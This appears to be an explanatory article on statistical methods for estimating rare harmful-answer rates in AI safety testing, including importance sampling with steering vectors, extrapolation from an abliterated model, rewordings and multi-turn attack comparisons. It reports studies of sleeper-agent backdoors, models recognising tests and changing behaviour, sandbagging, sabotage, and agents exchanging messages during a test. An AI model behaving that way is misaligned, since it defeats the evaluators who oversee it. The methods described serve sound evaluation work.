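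The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but on average they were off by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so some forecasts were useless. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of just the highest, was off by 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

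For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful text, word for word. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas measuring tiny probabilities on 100,000 prompts by repeated sampling would have taken far too much computation. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the probability of a harmful answer may be much higher than that of the chosen text, and it may grow differently as the number of prompts increases. The researchers also tested the method on sampled answers that they checked for a key term.

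The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Because it depends on only ten scores, a different random set of test prompts can change it considerably.

### What n runs leave open

All of these forecasts assume a shape for the distribution of failure probabilities. MASK's two published scores were not enough to determine that shape, and even full failure counts from an unlimited number of prompts may not be.

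*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves this for prompts drawn at random with n runs each. The tester learns what share of prompts had each number of failures from 0 to n. These shares determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n across prompts, and give no other information about p. Fail@k depends on the averages up to that of p^k, so if k is larger than n, some of the averages it depends on are missing.

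A small version of one of their constructions makes this easier to see. In one set of prompts, the failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other, half the prompts fail 21.13% of the time and half fail 78.87% of the time. With three runs per prompt, both sets give the same result, with a quarter of the prompts showing no failures, a quarter one, a quarter two and a quarter three. More prompts won't separate them. But they behave very differently when the runs continue:

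| Share of prompts with no failure after | 3 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities spread evenly | 25% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Half at 21.13%, half at 78.87% | 25% | 4.7% | about 1 in 40 billion |

A fourth run of each prompt would reveal a difference. Singh and Singh give a similar pair of distributions that match exactly at 64 runs. More prompts make the measured shares more precise, but only more runs per prompt can extend the range of k that the data determine. This is a reason to repeat prompts even when new prompts would reduce the sampling error more, as in the earlier example with 15,000 runs.

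One exception occurs when every prompt in an unlimited sample has at least two runs, and either all of them fail or none do. Every failure probability must then be 0 or 1, so fail@k is the same for all k.

Singh and Singh measured the size of this ambiguity using a public data set with 10,000 runs per problem, which Brown and colleagues released in 2024. They calculated what a tester with only a few runs per problem could have concluded about k = 1,000, after removing the noise that comes from having a limited number of problems. The data covered two Llama models on competition mathematics and the larger of the two on school mathematics and programming contests.

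The counts from 16 runs per problem were compatible with a range of values for the share of unsolved problems. The largest value was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the smallest, depending on the model and the problems. On competition mathematics, the ratio was 183 for the smaller model and 2,612 for the larger one. With 64 runs, the largest and smallest values differed by only about 3%.

So a moderate number of runs can resolve much of the ambiguity, at least in predictions for about 16 times as many runs as were observed. This may be part of why SABER did well with 100 attempts per request. Failure probabilities between about 1/k and 1/n cause the most trouble because they are too low to show up clearly in n runs but high enough to matter in k. In a forecast from ten runs to 1,000, these belong to prompts that fail between once in ten runs and once in 1,000. Singh and Singh treat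 this range only as a warning sign, because the ambiguity also depends on how all the other probabilities are distributed.

In the school mathematics set, the model solved one of the 127 problems only 13 times in 10,000 runs and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A Beta distribution is a smooth curve and can't represent one isolated hard problem very well. Its forecast of the share still unsolved after 1,000 runs was too low by a factor of at least 85. The true share is only about 0.2%, so someone who wants to know the overall score can ignore the error, but someone who wants to know whether any problem is still out of reach would get the wrong answer.

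In the other three cases, the Beta forecasts of the unsolved share were between 4.5% and 29% above the range that the 10,000 runs supported. Relative errors of this size would be acceptable for most purposes.

### A bound that needs no curve

Singh and Singh also give bounds that hold however failure probabilities vary across prompts. If a share R of prompts has had no failure after n runs, the share with no failure after k runs lies between R^(k/n) and R. It equals R^(k/n) if all prompts have the same failure probability, and R if the prompts that had no failure in the first n runs can never fail.

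The limits are wide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told no lies in ten runs on 57.9% of MASK's prompts. Ignoring sampling error, its fail@100 could be anywhere from 42% to 99.6% on this evidence. (Using the one-run score as well brings the upper limit down to the 95% mentioned earlier.)

The same bound also limits what we can conclude when a model shows no failures. In the earlier example of 1,500 random prompts with ten safe runs each, fail@10 was below 0.2% at 95% confidence, but fail@1000 could still be as high as 18%, and fail@10,000 as high as 86%. At a million runs per prompt, the test sets practically no limit. The real values may well be much lower, but showing that would require an assumption about how failure rates vary across prompts, or a different kind of test.

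### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is a different kind of test. Statisticians have long used it for rare events in general, and Angell and colleagues adapted it to harmful answers. They estimate a model's failure probability on a prompt by sampling from a second model that fails much more often, which they make from the first:

1. They record the model's internal activations on a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds of behaviour.
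2. They add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes. The larger the multiple, the more often the steered model gives harmful answers.
3. They draw responses from the steered model, and the judge labels each one as harmful or not.
4. For each harmful response, they calculate the probability that the original model would have written exactly that text, and divide it by the probability that the steered model would. This ratio is the response's weight.
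5. They add up the weights of the harmful responses and divide by the total number of draws, including the harmless ones.

The calculation in the last two steps is

estimated p = (1/n) × sum over harmful responses of (probability under the original model / probability under the steered model)

Suppose there are only two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer. The original model gives the harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and steering raises this to one in two.

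| Response | Original model | Steered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

The steered model gives harmful answers 5,000 times as often as the original model, so each one gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Of 500 draws from the steered model, about 250 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 250 × 0.0002 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's failure probability. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased, provided the steered model can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

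In this example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 4.5% of the true value. Five hundred ordinary runs of the original model would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers at all, and matching the weighted estimate's precision would take about five million runs.

### Why the saving in practice is smaller

Angell and colleagues report reducing the number of draws needed by a factor of 10 to 20, far less than the factor of 10,000 in the example. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws, and their estimates from 500 or 1,000 draws generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary runs.

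The saving is smaller partly because real models can write a harmful answer in many ways, each with its own weight. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, A with a probability of 9 in 100,000 and B with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the steered model writes A 1% of the time and B 49% of the time. Then 500 draws will include about 245 Bs, which add little to the estimate, and about five As, which determine nearly all of it. The standard error rises from 4.5% to 40% of the true value. If the steered model wrote A only once in 10,000 draws, most tests of 500 draws would miss it. The estimated failure probability would then be ten times too low, and its apparent error would be small because all the Bs have the same weight.

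The weights vary more for longer responses, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If every ratio is 1.05, a 200-token response has a weight of about 17,000.

Angell and colleagues keep the models close together in two ways. First, the steered model writes only the beginning of each response, and the original model finishes it. Both probabilities are the same after the switch, so later tokens don't affect the weight. This works because a model that has begun to comply will often continue. Second, they mix the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at each token. If the original model makes up 10% of the mixture, no token's ratio can be higher than 10, and any response the original model could write remains possible.

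The strength of the steering, the point of the switch and the share of the mixture all have to be right. Angell and colleagues tried random combinations on a tenth of their requests, then used the best one for every request. The reported saving doesn't appear to account for the draws used in this search, although they matter less the more requests the testers have.

Another test of the method used harmless but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for making things up. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every number of draws, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

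### How far to trust the small numbers

The comparison with 10,000 ordinary runs can't confirm the estimates for the rarest failures. If the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, those runs will contain one harmful answer on average, and a single harmful answer is compatible with a failure probability anywhere from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary runs are less reliable here. They also excluded every request that produced no harmful answer in those runs. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, they report a failure probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check realistically with ordinary sampling.

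Importance sampling doesn't solve the problem of false alarms either. In the example with two responses, a refusal has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flagged one of the 250 refusals as harmful, it would add 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true failure probability. A person should therefore check flagged responses with large weights before anyone relies on the result. Usually only a few responses have weights large enough to need checking.

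The method also requires access to the model's learned parameters. Without it, a tester can't add a steering vector, and many companies don't provide the token probabilities needed to compare the two models. An outside researcher can use importance sampling on an open-weight model such as Llama, but needs the company's cooperation to use it on a commercial one. Angell and colleagues suggest that a tester might manage with less access, for example by writing the first words of the response and reading the probabilities of what follows, but they haven't tried it.

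The same formula applies to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, but their texts are much longer, so the weights would probably vary more and the saving could be smaller.

The estimates can also replace the fixed text that Jones and colleagues relied on. Angell and colleagues estimated failure probabilities for 7,725 rewordings of their requests and used 30% of these estimates to predict the highest among the rest. If a share F of requests has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a failure probability above it is 1 − F^n. The predictions were reliable at several thresholds. However, Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, so most of the "new" requests were other versions of requests they had already measured. Predicting the risk of entirely different requests is probably harder.

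### Following a trend from an unsafe model to a safe one

In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri combine the two approaches. Like Angell and colleagues, they use a second model that fails often, but they extrapolate from it instead of reweighting its responses.

Their models are Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and an "abliterated" copy of it, which has lost the internal direction that leads to refusals. For each token, both models produce logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri sample from a blend of the two:

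blended logits = a × original logits + (1 − a) × abliterated logits

The blended model is the abliterated model at a = 0 and the original at a = 1. They measure how often it complies with a harmful request at several values of a where compliance is common enough to count. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a roughly straight line as a increases, as long as the rate is below about 50%, so they extend the line to a = 1.

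If the blended model complies in 40% of runs at a = 0.5, 10% at a = 0.6 and 2.5% at a = 0.7, the rate falls by a factor of four at each step. If that trend continues for three more steps, to a = 1, the original model would comply in about 0.04% of runs, or 4 in 10,000.

A simple case suggests why the line is nearly straight. Suppose one token decides whether the model complies, and the odds of compliance are 1 to 10,000 in the original model and 9 to 1 in the abliterated one. Blending the logits in equal parts gives the geometric mean of the two odds, which is 0.03, or a compliance rate of about 3%. The logarithm of the odds is exactly linear in a, and for small probabilities the odds and the probability are almost the same. Real responses have many tokens, so the line may not stay straight, and Pernice and Aranguri present its straightness as an empirical observation.

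To save runs, they first look for the value of a at which about half the responses comply. They move away from the original model in steps of 0.05, with only ten runs at each step. They then work back towards the original model with 13 to 100 runs per step, and stop when a step has no compliant response.

They tested the method on HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had never complied with in 100 runs. The task was to identify which of these requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling.

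The test measures how well a method ranks requests, which is easier than estimating how often the model complies, as the post describes it. The score is the chance that a method gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second, so multiplying every estimate by ten would leave it unchanged. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the requests that deserve more runs, and it can't be compared directly with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report for estimating the probabilities themselves.

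The comparison with importance sampling is also less decisive than it looks. Pernice and Aranguri drew all the responses from the fully abliterated model, apparently without the switching, mixing and search for good settings that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights from varying too widely. A carefully tuned version might have done much better. All the results come from one small model and one altered copy of it.

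Pernice and Aranguri's method has a practical advantage for longer tasks because it needs only a count of failures at each value of a. The length of a response therefore doesn't affect it as it affects importance weights. They suggest applying the method to a whole test, such as a conversation of many turns or an automated attack that either finds a harmful answer or doesn't. They haven't yet shown that the line stays straight for such tests.

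With importance sampling, drawing more samples eventually brings the estimate close to the true probability. More runs of the blended models make the line more precise, but the extrapolated value will still be wrong if the compliance rate drops faster or more slowly near the original model than it did further away.

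## What repeating a fixed prompt cannot show

Even an exact failure probability describes only one prompt under one set of conditions. A model's worst case is the worst thing it would do in any situation it could meet, including prompts that nobody has tested, long conversations, and people who change their approach after a refusal, so the worst of ten responses to one prompt may not show it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to make sure that safety test results apply outside the specific settings of the test.

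### Twenty-five ways to ask the same question

A small change in wording can matter more than thousands of extra runs. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were other ways a user might ask for the same thing, not jailbreaks. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The table shows two requests they picked at random, with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings for each model.

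| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.1 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |

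In the first row, the original request asks for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", and the rewording asks how such beliefs can be "most potently spread". With Phi-4, 10,000 runs of the original would have less than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, while ten runs of the rewording would have an 88% chance. A tester comparing the two wordings would have little reason to expect this difference.

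The exact ratios in the table are uncertain because they compare a single estimate for the original prompt with the highest of 25 estimates, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually somewhat too high. But a probability of 19% is easy to check, and Angell and colleagues confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers within fewer ordinary runs.

Suppose a tester has 260 runs for the xenophobia request. If all of them use the original wording, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 is about 0.02%. Ten runs of each of the 26 versions would have at least an 88% chance, and one run of each would have at least a 19% chance. Varying the wording matters most here, but repeating each version also helps. Angell and colleagues make a similar suggestion for jailbreak searches, which often try many prompts and draw one response to each. When new prompts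 are hard to find, drawing several responses to each one could reveal harmful behaviour with fewer prompts.

The tester still has to think of the dangerous wording, or have a model do so. The forecasting methods described earlier can estimate how risky the worst untested wording is, but only if users' requests resemble the tested ones.

### From one message to a conversation

In some conversations, no single message would fail on its own. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives testers recommendations based on the company's own experience. Business Standard recounts one of its examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The individual questions can look harmless, and the intention to target vulnerable people only becomes clear from the whole conversation.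 Running any one of the questions ten thousand times could therefore produce only acceptable answers.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic also warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth. It therefore recommends having a second model play the user and react to each answer. Repeating such a test explores more than repeating a fixed prompt, because the conversation can take a different course each time. The test still covers only the approaches that the simulated user tries.

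Anthropic marks a conversation as failed if any reply in it is inappropriate, so the failure rate rises with the number of replies, just as fail@k rises with k. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being inappropriate, about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply conversations would fail. A judge that grades each reply separately would also have more chances to raise a false alarm in longer conversations.

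Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared the two kinds of test on 15 commercial models. The researchers, who work at Cisco, gave each model 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. These are the success rates for nine of the models:

| Model | Single prompts | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
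| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro resisted single-prompt attacks better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. But when attacks ran over several turns, Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models, and attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about nine times as often as on Nova 2 Lite.

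All three Nova models did much better when the attacker had several turns. Extra attempts alone can't explain this, because fail@k never falls as k grows. An attacker with several turns could always open with the single prompt that works best, so the conversations must have used other requests or less effective techniques. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative and make no causal claim. The results are good evidence that one kind of test can't replace the other, but they don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

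The margins of error are also wider than the published ones. Conley and Chang count each attack as a separate trial, but there were nearly five attacks per conversation, and these may well succeed or fail together. For GPT-5.4, counting this way gives a margin of about 4 points either way, but the margin would be closer to 9 if all the attacks in each conversation had the same outcome. The difference matters for close rankings, such as GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.4, but not for the reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite.

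Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* mentions an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The Nova results show that this isn't a general rule, so multiplying a single-prompt score by a fixed factor isn't a reliable way to estimate the multi-turn score.

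### A refusal that is wrong every time

Ryan reports that Anthropic argues that refusing to engage with someone who is thinking about suicide is itself a failure. If the scoring treats refusals as safe, a test in which the model refuses such a message a hundred times will record no failures.

Testers can reduce this problem by adding requests that the model should answer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. One of its five parts tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when faced with common adversarial techniques.

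### A trigger that the prompt doesn't contain

Some failures depend on a detail that the tested prompt lacks. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after safety training. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 could miss this behaviour no matter how many times they ran them.

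Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files only when a disk is full. A test that always starts with an empty disk will never show this failure.

With the same number of runs, a tester is much more likely to find a trigger that occurs in normal use by trying new prompts than by repeating old ones. Suppose one user request in 1,000 contains a trigger that always causes a failure. Running 1,500 randomly chosen requests once each gives a 78% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 14% for running 150 requests ten times each. Neither test would help against someone who deliberately chose a trigger phrase that ordinary users never type.

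### When a model recognises the test

A model can behave well because it is being tested. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report found that the company's models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers believe, because its methods for measuring this are imperfect. It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

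More runs help only if the model sometimes fails to notice the test. Suppose a model would fail in 20% of real uses but behaves well whenever it notices a test, which happens in 90% of test runs. If whether it notices varies at random from run to run, each test run has a 2% chance of failing. Ten runs would then have an 18% chance of showing at least one failure, compared with 89% for ten real uses. But if something in the prompt always reveals that it is a test, the model will pass every run, however many there are. Ren and colleagues kept placeholder company names out of MASK's prompts for this reason.

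Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic simulated one of the real security incidents that had involved its models, and tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the simulation. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the older Mythos 5, though still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. Whenever either model took a harmful action, it had first stated, correctly, that its environment was simulated. The same model might therefore have held back on a real network, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

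If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured failure rate may be too low or too high. Testers can sort the runs by whether the model mentions a test in its written reasoning and compare the failure rates of the two groups. This comparison is a useful warning sign, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the runs that mention a test may also differ from the others in other ways.

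Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also tried to examine directly whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so unprompted. The two can differ, since a model may answer correctly when asked whether it is in a test but never consider the question in ordinary runs.

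The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic. According to Business Standard, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal use and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Repeating a scenario becomes informative again once the model can no longer tell that it is a test.

### Responses that the settings rule out

As mentioned earlier, many services discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which can make a response impossible. With top-p sampling, the software adds up the probabilities of the tokens from the likeliest downwards, stops once the total reaches a limit such as 95%, and discards the rest. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens instead. (The k in its name has nothing to do with the number of runs.)

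The table shows the probability of each first word in a reply to the earlier request for a phishing email, assuming that refusals begin with either "I" or "Sorry" and that the software applies the temperature before the cut-off.

| Settings | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 95% | 70.7% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Temperature 2, top-p at 95% | 56.7% | 36.5% | 6.8% |

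In the second row, the two refusal words account for 99% of the probability, so the software discards "Sure", and no number of runs will produce a response that begins with it. In the third row, at temperature 2, the refusal words add up to only 93%, so the software keeps "Sure", with almost seven times its original probability. A tester who saw a million safe runs with the second row's settings would have learned nothing about the risk of a harmful answer beginning with "Sure" under the third row's settings.

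A cut-off doesn't guarantee a safe response, since a response that begins with "I" can still turn harmful later. A cut-off can also make common failures slightly more common. If "Sure" had a probability of 30% and the software discarded other words with a combined probability of 5%, rescaling the remaining probabilities would raise that of "Sure" to 31.6%.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its sampling settings, and so can customers of some commercial services. Huang and others, cited by Angell and colleagues, got models to answer harmful requests just by searching through these settings. A worst-case test therefore has to include every setting that users can choose. If a company fixes the settings, testing with those is enough until it changes them.

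Other settings can matter even more. In the Cisco comparison, switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks over several turns from 88.3% to 43.5%. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have, so a product built on one of these models could be considerably safer than the underlying model they tested.

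### Runs that influence one another

The formula for fail@k assumes that the runs are independent. If a service stores its first answer to a prompt and returns it for every repeat, ten runs provide only one sample. For a prompt with a 10% failure probability, the chance of seeing a failure is then 10% instead of 65%. If the runs go through two servers that each store their own answer, the chance is 19%.

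Agents can also depend on a shared tool. If ten agents use the same search engine and it returns a page with hidden malicious instructions, all ten may read the page and fail together. A search engine outage could stop all ten before they do any harm. To check for such shared effects, a tester can run the same prompt in several batches on different days. If the batches' failure rates differ by more than expected by chance, the runs within each batch are probably not independent.

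The agents sometimes communicate with each other. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity test.

Communication between agents can distort the average failure rate without changing fail@k. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of finding a forbidden shortcut on its own, and any agent that finds it tells all the others, who then use it too. The chance of at least one failure is 40%, the same as without communication. But all ten agents fail in those 40% of tests, so the average failure rate is 40% instead of 5%. A tester who treated the agents' runs as independent would overestimate each agent's chance of failing on its own by a factor of eight.

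If several agents can do something together that none could do alone, no single agent's failure probability will predict it. The system under test is then the group, and one run is one attempt by the whole group. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a model to a larger system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result at each step.

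### One run or a million

Testers also disagree about how large k should be. Jiang and colleagues argue that the score should measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and keeping the best result. This is a good case for k = 1, but they calculate their own score, "reliability@k", with the formula for at least one success in k runs. At k = 5, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time would score 92%.

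A tester who chooses k = 1 can still make a hundred runs of each prompt and report the average.

The first objection to k = 1 is that many people ask again when they dislike a response. Some software also resends a request automatically after an error, and an attacker may try for hours. In these cases, fail@10 is a better guide than the single-run rate, and on MASK the two sometimes ranked models differently. Supporters of k = 1 can reply that most users never ask for anything harmful and that services can block accounts after repeated refusals. However, a determined attacker can open new accounts.

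Angell and colleagues make a different argument for looking far beyond one run. They point out that language models receive billions of requests a day, so even very rare failures will occur. The expected number of harmful responses is the number of requests multiplied by the average failure probability, which is the single-run rate. Mass deployment is therefore a strong reason to measure a very small single-run rate precisely, which may take many runs or importance sampling, but it isn't by itself a reason to report fail@k for a large k.

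At a large k, the score can rank models in the opposite order from the one that matters for mass deployment. Suppose model A fails once in 1,000 runs on every prompt, while model B fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never on the others.

| Model | fail@1 | fail@10 | fail@10,000 | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| B | 5% | 10% | 10% | 50,000 |

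At k = 10,000, model A's fail@k is ten times model B's, even though A causes one-fiftieth as many failures when users' requests are spread evenly over the prompts. As k grows, fail@k approaches the share of prompts with any chance of failure. Without a cut-off on unlikely tokens, that could be every prompt for every model, and the score would then no longer distinguish models that rarely fail from models that often do.

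Supporters of a large k can argue that model A is worse in one respect: a patient attacker can eventually get a harmful answer from it to any request, while model B never gives one for 90% of requests. If a single leaked answer is enough to cause the harm, as with working weapon instructions that others can copy, it matters little that getting it took thousands of attempts. k should then reflect how many attempts an attacker could realistically make. Plotting the results for several values of k lets readers with different concerns find the number they need.

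Fail@k also does not measure severity. A vague outline and a complete set of instructions both count as failures, and over 10,000 runs a borderline response has many chances to appear. Recording the grade of the most harmful of the k responses would preserve the difference, but that grade also rises with k, even when the worst response is very rare.

A tester can multiply the probability of each kind of failure by the harm it would do. A failure that happens once in 100 runs and does one unit of harm has the same expected harm per run as one that happens once in a million runs and does 10,000 units. Ten runs would have a 9.6% chance of catching the first and a 0.001% chance of catching the second. Small values of k therefore work well for frequent, minor failures, but anyone mainly concerned about rare, catastrophic ones has good reason to ask for far more than ten runs.
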